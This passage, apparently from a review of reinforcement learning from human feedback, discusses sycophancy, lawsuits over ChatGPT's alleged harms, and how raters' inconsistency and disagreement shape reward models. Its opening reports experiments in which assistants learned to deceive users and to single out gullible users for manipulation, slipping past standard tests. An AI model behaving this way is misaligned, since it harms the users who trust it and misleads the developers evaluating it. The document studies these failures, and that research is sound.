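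The assistant learned to get users' approval by harmful means. In a therapy-like setting, one model told a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a week at work. In another setting, the assistant learned to tell customers that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Such a lie gets a thumbs-up only because customers rate the answer before they find out that they have no booking.

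The team then made only 2% of the simulated users gullible, so that they would reward manipulative answers. The assistant still learned to recognize these users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

The majority offers so little protection because the formula for the trained model applies to each prompt separately. If a prompt reveals who is asking, other users' preferences don't matter. Suppose the base policy gives a manipulative answer 1% of the time, and that such an answer scores 3 points higher than a proper one with gullible users and 3 points lower with others. At β = 2, training raises the rate to about 80% with gullible users and lowers it to about 1 in 40,000 with the rest. If 2% of users are gullible, the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.6%. A developer who looked only at the average would see a small change and could easily miss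 that the model now manipulates gullible users most of the time. If the model couldn't tell the two groups apart, the majority's dislike of manipulative answers would make them almost vanish.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reliably detect the trained models' harmful behavior, because the prompts in those tests don't resemble messages from a gullible user. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing safety data into the training and using another language model to filter out harmful answers before the assistant learned from them. Both methods helped in some settings but backfired in others, and the assistant sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the filter didn't catch.

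This experiment shows what optimizing for user feedback can do, but provides little evidence of how often it happens in products. The users were language models following a script, the assistants were small, and training mainly rewarded simulated clicks, whereas user feedback would be one of several signals in training a commercial model. Real gullibility is also harder to recognize than the scripted kind, but a commercial assistant that remembers earlier conversations has far more information about a user than a single chat provides.

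### The lawsuits

People who say that ChatGPT harmed them, and the families of some who died, have brought dozens of suits against OpenAI. Many of the plaintiffs allege that the company built its product to win approval at users' expense. Their complaints give only one side.

Several of the complaints concern delusions. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law alleges in its *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that ChatGPT drew Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, into a crisis that cost him money and his reputation. Its parallel complaint concerns Jacob Irwin, who came to believe in a theory of faster-than-light travel and spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals. Both complaints allege that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and knew that some users would suffer depression and psychosis as a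 result.

Other suits concern suicide and medical advice. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's petition against OpenAI cites parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide, and others who say it told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe. He died after taking the combination. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a suit claiming that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on his mental health treatment.

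The courts have combined many of the private cases in California into one coordinated proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more cases on October 14, 2026, and expected them to join the proceeding.

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) seeks to hold Altman personally liable and cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o had become overly supportive, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no." That ratio is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it doesn't show how often "no" would have been the right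 answer.

On June 12, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covers ChatGPT's sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged, among other topics, according to Harvey (2026) in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September.

Then, on October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The suits share lawyers and long passages of text. They mainly claim that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not, but they also use the training of the model as evidence. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the states' allegation that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time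 with it. The states argue that this trust made the chatbot's bad advice more dangerous. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also ask the courts to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that these models are aligned with human values.

Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman over harmful advice and a chatbot the state calls addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California's suit, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, opens with a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack has no evident connection with users' approval.

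The eight state cases were new in mid-October, and Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* stressed at the time that no court had made findings on them. OpenAI has emphasized its safeguards in response. It answered Florida by pointing to a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors, a tool that predicts users' ages, and parental controls, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). It answered the eight states by mentioning break reminders and parental controls, conceded that "no system can be perfect," and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). These measures all work outside the model or apply to young users, and OpenAI's statements don't address whether it rewarded the model for pleasing people.

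### What the suits would have to prove about training

The states may not need to prove much about training, because a consumer protection claim depends mainly on whether OpenAI's public statements were misleading. A state could win if ChatGPT gave dangerous advice often enough and the company knew this while calling the product safe.

The plaintiffs would need more evidence to prove that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic. They would have to identify which version of the model a person was using, because OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly. Their best public evidence is OpenAI's admissions about the April 2025 update, but that update was live for less than a week. For conversations in other months, they would need evidence about other versions.

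Plaintiffs would then have to show that a reward for approval or engagement made such answers more common in that version. Only OpenAI has the checkpoints and reward signals needed to test this, but plaintiffs can ask a court to order the company to hand them over. Internal A/B test results would also matter, especially if they show that OpenAI chose a more flattering version over a less flattering one because people used it more.

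Intent is even harder to prove. OpenAI says that its published rules for the model discourage sycophancy and that the April behavior was unintended. It also acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk beforehand and that the company launched despite some testers' doubts. These facts would support a claim of carelessness better than a claim that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, and they don't show that anyone expected psychosis.

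Finally, the answers must have contributed to the injury. The Science experiments provide limited evidence for this by showing that flattery can shift an ordinary person's judgment in one sitting. But a half-point change in willingness to apologize is far from a delusional disorder, and the study did not rule out the effects of illness, isolation or other people in any particular case.

Some of the alleged harms may have nothing to do with user approval. If ChatGPT told a teenager that a mixture of drugs was safe, it may have been telling him what he wanted to hear, but it may also have made a factual error or failed to refuse as it had been trained to. If the same version of the model also called the mixture safe when asked neutrally, a reward for pleasing users would be a poor explanation. His family might still have a strong case against the company for selling a product that gave such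 advice.

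## When one rater gives contradictory judgments

A reward model can learn a rater's preference for flattery, but some ratings may not reflect any preference. The same person may score an answer highly on Monday and poorly on Thursday, or change their judgment because the request is worded differently.

A rater is inconsistent if they judge the same thing differently on two occasions, or judge two things differently when the only difference between them shouldn't matter, such as wording or position on the screen. Raters can disagree with each other without being inconsistent, since two people with opposite values can each apply their own values consistently. Researchers can't detect inconsistency in most preference data, because raters seldom see the same comparison twice.

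### Four kinds of contradiction

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many people seemed to have no opinion but gave an answer anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens in RLHF and sort raters' contradictions into four types.

A non-attitude is a rating from someone who holds no view on the matter. Researchers can test for one by showing the rater the same item again later. A rater with no view has no reason to give the same answer again, unless they remember it.

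A constructed preference is a judgment that the rater forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In a classic experiment, people chose differently when a 90% survival rate was described as a 10% mortality rate. Researchers can therefore test for constructed preferences by rewording an item without changing its meaning. Repeating the original wording might miss the problem, because the same words could prompt the same thoughts.

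A measurement artifact comes from the rating task itself. The rater may have misread the scale, skipped reading an answer, or favored whichever answer was on the left. Researchers can test for a left-side preference by swapping the positions of the two answers, and for carelessness by including a few answers that any attentive reader would reject.

The fourth type is a real but unsettled preference, in which the rater cares about the issue but hasn't made up their mind. A set of related items can test for this. For example, someone with a real view on whether chatbots should take political sides should lean the same way across several political prompts, even if their scores vary. A settled preference would pass all of these tests and also predict what the person chooses in practice.

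None of the tests detects a rater who consistently misunderstands the task. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may be consistent while answering different questions. Interviewing the raters is one way to find out how they interpret the task.

### Contradictions in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets built for other purposes. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Most of them chatted with some of 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect," which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. Up to four models answered a person's first message, and the person's favorite then gave two answers to each later message. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire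 and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were borderline by design.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as a conflict if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

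Some of these conflicts may not be contradictions. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 involved the same prompt and the same answer. In the rest, the text differed at least slightly, which might justify different scores. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was meant to be worse than the other. In one pair, one prompt was about how to gain the trust of children under 12, and the other was about teenagers aged 14 to 16. A rater who scored those two prompts 20 points apart would count toward the 35.7%, but may have had a good reason to.

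The other three pairs are a better test, because each contained two wordings of essentially the same request. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%.

In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. On average, raters also scored the second wording 15 points lower. They may have reacted to the vocabulary or taken "maximize reactor power output" for an ordinary engineering goal.

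The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of their similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a count of 43,933 similar pairs, not the count of 683. According to Kirk and colleagues, PRISM contains 42,306 pairs of competing answers to opening messages. So most pairs in the larger count are probably different answers to the same prompt, which raters are supposed to score differently.

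To classify contradictions by type, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt.

| Type | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | Accurate answer about burying a geocache | 89, 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | Noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
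| Measurement artifact | 4 | Answer that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled | 1 | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The most striking example of a non-attitude is in the ratings of a reply to a greeting. A user typed "Hello," the model greeted them and asked how it could help, and the same person scored that reply 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to think of any view about greetings that would explain all three scores.

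The contradiction may also come from the slider that raters used to give scores. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM scores cluster at exactly 50, which is what the interface recorded if a rater didn't move the slider. A model could give the same answer twice in one turn, and a rater who saw both might score one and leave the other alone, so the 50 would not reflect a judgment. Three of the other eight PRISM examples in the paper also pair a 50 with a score of 91 or 100.

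The researchers classified each case by reading the exchange and judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, without running a separate test for each type. This criterion largely explains why they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes. The 44 cases were chosen for their conflicting scores, so they can't show how common each type is among ratings in general.

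Kirk and colleagues had earlier examined duplicate answers without selecting for conflicting ratings, and raters appeared far more consistent. One person's scores for identical answers to the same prompt differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8, compared with an average of 35.4 when different people rated the same answer. But most people who rated duplicates saw them together on one screen, which makes it easy to be consistent.

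### Asking again three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, 10 raters repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Where they had originally found one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again 59% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. The sample is very small, but the setup resembles how developers collect preference data. The researchers then tested their models only on comparisons where the rater had found one answer much better.

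A simple model can produce 68% agreement. Suppose a rater has a settled preference, but each judgment departs from it at random 20% of the time. Two judgments then both match the preference 64% of the time and both depart from it 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose the ones with no real basis. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then justified each choice. Four times per person, the justification page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not object in 91% of these cases. One person had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" by reference to Venus, but when shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

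This doesn't prove that the original choices were meaningless. The page showed only one answer, so people may have forgotten which they had picked, or they may have noticed the swap and not bothered to complain. Some of their explanations still described the answer they had originally chosen. But a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a rater had a stable reason.

### Random errors and shared errors

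The damage from contradictory ratings depends on whether the errors are random. If raters' choices flip at random with probability ε, a true preference p appears in the data as

observed preference = p × (1 − ε) + (1 − p) × ε

If 20% of choices are flipped, a true preference of 90% appears as 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. The better answer still scores higher as long as fewer than half of the choices are flipped. If the base policy gives the two answers equally often, training at β = 2 makes it give the better one 89% of the time, compared with 99% with clean data.

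A developer could train harder to make up for the smaller gap, but noise shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones. A true preference of 60% appears as 56% and keeps about 59% of its score gap, while the 90% preference keeps only 48%. A mild liking for a friendly opening line would thus gain weight relative to a strong dislike of a dangerous error.

Wu tested the effect of noise by randomly flipping labels in Anthropic's hh-rlhf data and training two small reward models on the result. The average score gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for one model and 33% for the other. The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy, meaning how often it picks the answer that raters preferred. Accuracy barely changed, falling by less than one percentage point when 10% of labels were flipped.

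It also mattered which pairs were reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were closest nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This is a concern because raters seem most likely to contradict themselves on close calls. The experiment probably overstates the danger, though, because Wu reversed all of the close calls, and a rater guessing at random would get only about half of them wrong.

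Developers can reduce random error by having several people judge each comparison. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. But voting increases error when an item misleads people so that each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the five is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 such raters would be wrong about 98% of the time.

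### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in PluriHarms is partly systematic. The less consistent half of the raters judged the prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If they are right, giving every rater's judgments equal weight would bias the data toward lower harm ratings.

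According to the paper, filtering out the less consistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but the detailed results suggest a smaller effect. The team repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% matches the two counts added together. Some of these verdicts would probably have changed however the team divided the raters, because many of the prompts were borderline.

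A more serious problem is that nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. The team instead measured inconsistency by comparing how widely each person's scores varied among different prompts on one theme, such as child harm, with how widely they varied among random sets of prompts that the person had rated. If one rater gives five prompts about weapons 95, 100, 90, 100 and 95, and another gives them 20, 90, 40, 100 and 60, the second looks less consistent but may have noticed that some requests were milder. Li and colleagues built the dataset to include such differences. A strict rater's scores on serious themes are also close to the top of the scale, which leaves less room for variation, so part of the link between consistency and severity could come from the measure itself.

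Even a sound measure of consistency wouldn't show that the consistent raters were right. Training on their judgments alone would probably make a model refuse more requests, including some from people with good reasons to ask. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful the borderline prompts really are, and PluriHarms has no correct ratings to check against.

### Raters under strain

A rater's judgments might also shift with their mood or exhaustion. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who work for long periods under distressing conditions may come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user and are slow to offer advice. They call this distortion rater state bias. If the conditions don't change, the bias could stay the same from day to day, so repeating a few items in the same week might not reveal it.

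In their hypothetical example, raters make 20% of their judgments under strain, and strain raises the chance that they pick the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. An even split in the data becomes 53 to 47, and this modest shift gives the comforting answer a lead of 0.12 in reward score. At β = 5, a model that began by giving the two answers equally often would give the comforting one about 65% of the time.

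These numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have collected no data. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. They acknowledge that little is known about people who compare chatbot answers. They propose an audit to look for the comforting style in models' answers to 200 prompts, half about grief, trauma or loneliness and the rest neutral or close to what a model would refuse for safety reasons. They plan a pilot that would compare three versions of Tülu 3.

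The pilot could show whether the measurements work, but not whether strained raters affected the model, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for it. A direct test would track whether a rater's choices change as they see more distressing material. This requires each rater's history, which only the companies and their contractors have.

### Would filtering help?

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that better statistics can handle the noise. A developer who knows that 20% of choices flip at random can invert the formula above to correct an observed 74% to (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 90%. More elaborate models estimate each rater's reliability or each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such tools exist but argue that the four types need different treatment, such as dropping a rating with no view behind it but rewriting a badly worded question. They also accept that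 someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. The statistical approach is convincing for random flips but much less so for an error that raters share, because it looks exactly like a shared preference in the data.

Ghafouri and colleagues say that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, so screening out careless raters wouldn't eliminate them. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company couldn't avoid the problem by hiring raters based on those traits. They recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person.

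Rejecting raters who often contradict themselves would catch some people who answer at random, but it would miss others and reject some fairly consistent raters. Suppose a developer requires raters to repeat their choice on at least 14 of 20 comparisons. About 6% of people who choose at random would pass, and about 9% of those who repeat their choices 80% of the time on average would fail. A rater who always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score.

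The simplest defense of current practice is that developers collect so many ratings that random errors largely average out. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. InstructGPT is some evidence for this, since people who had supplied none of its training data preferred its answers about as often as those who had. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that many raters share, and how often they share mistakes is unknown.

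Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves a reward model. A developer could test this by training one reward model on the more consistent raters' judgments and another on an equally large random sample, then comparing the resulting assistants. The comparison would need a standard independent of both groups, because a test built from the consistent raters' judgments would favor the model trained on them. For factual questions, that standard could be the correct answers. Borderline judgments of harm have no agreed correct answers, so the comparison couldn't establish whether filtering improves those judgments.

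## When raters disagree with each other

When two raters prefer different answers, one of them may have overlooked a mistake, they may understand the instructions differently, or they may want different things from an assistant. In all three cases, the preference data contain only one vote for each answer.

### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's main contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and contractors who had supplied no training data agreed about 77% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and calls this poor.

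These figures are less impressive than they sound, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. With more options, chance agreement is lower. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an early project in which researchers picked the best of four answers and agreed 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. To compare such figures, we can subtract the chance rate from the agreement rate, then divide by 100% minus the chance rate. This gives 0.47 for the four-way choices, 0.46 for InstructGPT's contractors and 0.26 for Anthropic.

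An average agreement rate also doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs of answers. Raters would agree 73% of the time if they split 84 to 16 on every pair, but also if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. In the second case, more than half of the pairs would have no majority view to learn.

Newer studies of safety judgments find similar levels of disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. People rating the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases, though this counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha is a fairer measure, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For toxicity ratings, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44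 among Black participants. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers judged how well assistants supported users' agency, and the alpha between each worker's score and the average of the others' scores was 0.32.

### Error, different readings and different values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement about safety. A rater can misunderstand the task or make a mistake, for example by judging the user's request when told to judge the model's answer. A rule can be ambiguous. If it forbids "offensive language," raters may disagree about whether a history lesson that quotes a slur breaks it. And raters can understand both the task and the rule but disagree about what is harmful.

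Developers can reduce rater errors with training and quality checks, and they can reduce ambiguity by rewriting the rule. Neither will settle a difference in values, so the developer has to decide how to accommodate it. A majority vote handles all three causes in the same way, even though each calls for a different response.

There is good evidence that error and ambiguity cause some of the disagreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion can reveal an overlooked mistake, but it can also lead people to give in to a confident colleague.

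Anthropic's 2022 project largely left crowdworkers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a developer should improve the question where raters understand such a word differently, and personalize answers only where people's values differ. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave a single overall verdict agreed 61.7% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. An overall verdict requires each rater to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. With separate questions, the developer makes that decision when combining the two scores.

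Ambiguity is often hard to tell apart from a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that answers should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood." Any clarification would favor somebody's understanding of freedom. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a safety dataset, describes a similar difficulty when its researchers and annotators disagreed over how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control and marijuana legalization. Over two months, agreement in the batches the researchers inspected rose from 60–70% to around 90%. The annotators may have come to share the researchers' views, or may just have learned which label the researchers would accept.

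*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two public datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of answers, to find out which causes of disagreement are common. Raters differed over which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where every preference was slight. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and labeled the likely causes. The table shows the main causes, and a pair could have several.

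| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of this disagreement is about taste. A user who gets a longer answer than they wanted loses little, so a developer can reasonably follow the majority on length. A minority of cases involve errors that some raters miss or mind less than others do. The labels for these causes are somewhat uncertain, because researchers who independently labeled the same pairs agreed only moderately.

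Oesterling and colleagues propose a way to find what raters disagree about without asking them to explain themselves. They list 483 concepts that can matter for safety, such as ammunition, and use software to record which ones each text contains. They then fit a simple model to each rater's past labels to show which concepts lead that rater to call a text unsafe. In tests with language models as the raters, the simple models predicted more than 80% of the labels. Comparing two raters' models can show that one rater objects to any mention of drugs and the other doesn't. Someone still has to find out whether the first rater misread the rule or disagrees with it.

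### When a small gain outvotes a large loss

Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A compared with answer B, and the other 40% lose 10. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of comparisons. But giving everyone A changes the average benefit by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10, or −3.4. A reward model fitted to these choices scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If the base policy gives the two answers equally often, training at β = 5 makes it give A, the harmful answer, 88% of the time.

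*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for students from low-income families, so the assistant learns not to mention the grants. Most users benefit slightly, but some poorer students never learn how they could pay for college.

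How consistently people choose can reveal some of the missing information. If each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, those who gain 1 unit from A pick it only 73% of the time, while those who lose 10 almost never do. A then gets 44% of the votes, and the reward model correctly favors B. But this works only when the majority's gain is small. If the majority gained 3 units, they would pick A 95% of the time and it would win 57% of comparisons, even though its average effect would still be −2.2 units.

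A developer could give more weight to stronger preferences. Anthropic recorded preference strength in 2022 but did not use it this way. But one person's 9 out of 10 may be another's 6, and a rater who wants more influence can exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### When a third answer changes the winner

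With three answers, a reward model can even go against the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority of raters prefers A to each of the other answers. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted with equal weight on all three pairs gives B the highest score, about 0.31 above A's. It predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when 40% do. If the developer leaves C out of the comparisons, A's score is 0.41 above B's.

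This happens because each answer has only one score, and no set of three scores can match all three percentages. The best-fitting scores predict the same total number of wins for each answer as it actually got. An answer with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the answers by total wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, standard reward learning ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and scores that can take any value. Real reward models are trained on only a few answers to each prompt and have to generalize from other prompts, so they may not follow the rule exactly.

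B is a defensible choice here, since nobody ranks it last. But the result depends on C, which is troubling because nobody ranks C first and it may be in the data only because an older model happened to write it. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% said they preferred C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and their favorite, A, would win.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

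Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's income, the day of the week or the question the rater was answering. They tested the last of these on hh-rlhf, Anthropic's preference dataset. In one part, crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer, and in the other, the labels showed which answer was less harmful. The input to a reward model trained on both parts does not include which question produced each label.

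The researchers trained one reward model on each part and one on the whole dataset. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an assistant into a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. On ordinary prompts, they measured how often each model picked the answer that raters had found more helpful.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
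|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness alone resisted most jailbreaks but did no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model judged helpfulness nearly as well as the one trained for it, but it favored the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreaks. Even when raters make no mistakes and hold ordinary values, a harmful answer that does what the user asked can score high enough on helpfulness to outweigh the harm.

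### Whose judgments the data contain

Anthropic recruited its 2022 crowdworkers mainly in the United States, after finding in spot checks that an international pool did worse work. About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the early data. A preference that most of those 20 shared could shape the reward model even if few users shared it.

The PRISM dataset was an attempt to widen the range of raters. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that its participants are still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and that all of them speak English. People without access to online paid work are also missing.

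The choice of participants changed which of the 21 models did best. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this may be because people in different places asked about different things.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample, took the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how other people had rated it. Models chosen by men alone suited the population less well than models chosen by a representative sample. Models chosen by white participants did slightly better across the whole population, but worse among participants who were not white. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time among the four or so models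 they were shown.

Ali and colleagues found that men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did (the percentage probably refers to the odds of a higher rating). Conservatives saw more emotional awareness in the answers than liberals did, and Black participants saw more than White participants did. The team then fine-tuned seven small models on each group's ratings and had GPT-4o-mini grade the results. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was about 5 points higher when models were trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', and on White participants' ratings rather than Black participants'.

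This is good evidence that the choice of raters affects the model. It doesn't show which group's ratings were better, because emotional awareness here means whatever GPT-4o-mini labels as such. Agreement on toxicity was also low within each group, so hiring raters by quota would capture only part of the variety in people's judgments. A smaller study, *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), found no significant effect of location or language on whether people preferred safer answers, but its 57 participants were too few to rule one out.

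### Keeping the disagreement in the data

The simplest remedy is to keep or average the ratings instead of taking a majority vote. In another experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, averaging them by 23, and taking a majority vote by 16. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 4. Keeping every rating also provides more training examples, which may explain some of its advantage. But averaging leaves one rating per answer, as a majority vote does, and it still reduced toxicity much more.

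Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual rating. One of their models, trained to predict scores from 1 to 5, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

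Zhang et al. and Siththaranjan et al. therefore both train reward models that output a distribution of scores for each answer. An answer that everyone finds mediocre and one that people either love or hate can have the same average, but the second has a much wider spread. A cautious developer can rank answers by the low end of their distributions instead of the average. When Siththaranjan et al. ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each distribution, their best model favored the harmful answer on 13% of jailbreaks, down from 25% for the standard model, though its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points lower. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since the same model favored the harmful answer on 32% of jailbreaks when they ranked answers by the average.

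The drawback of caution is that a few strong objections can rule out an answer. That is desirable if the objectors have spotted instructions for a weapon, but less so if they dislike any discussion of contraception. A wide spread of ratings could also come from carelessness, an unclear rule or a difference in values, and the spread alone doesn't show which.

### Voting rules and the limits of comparisons

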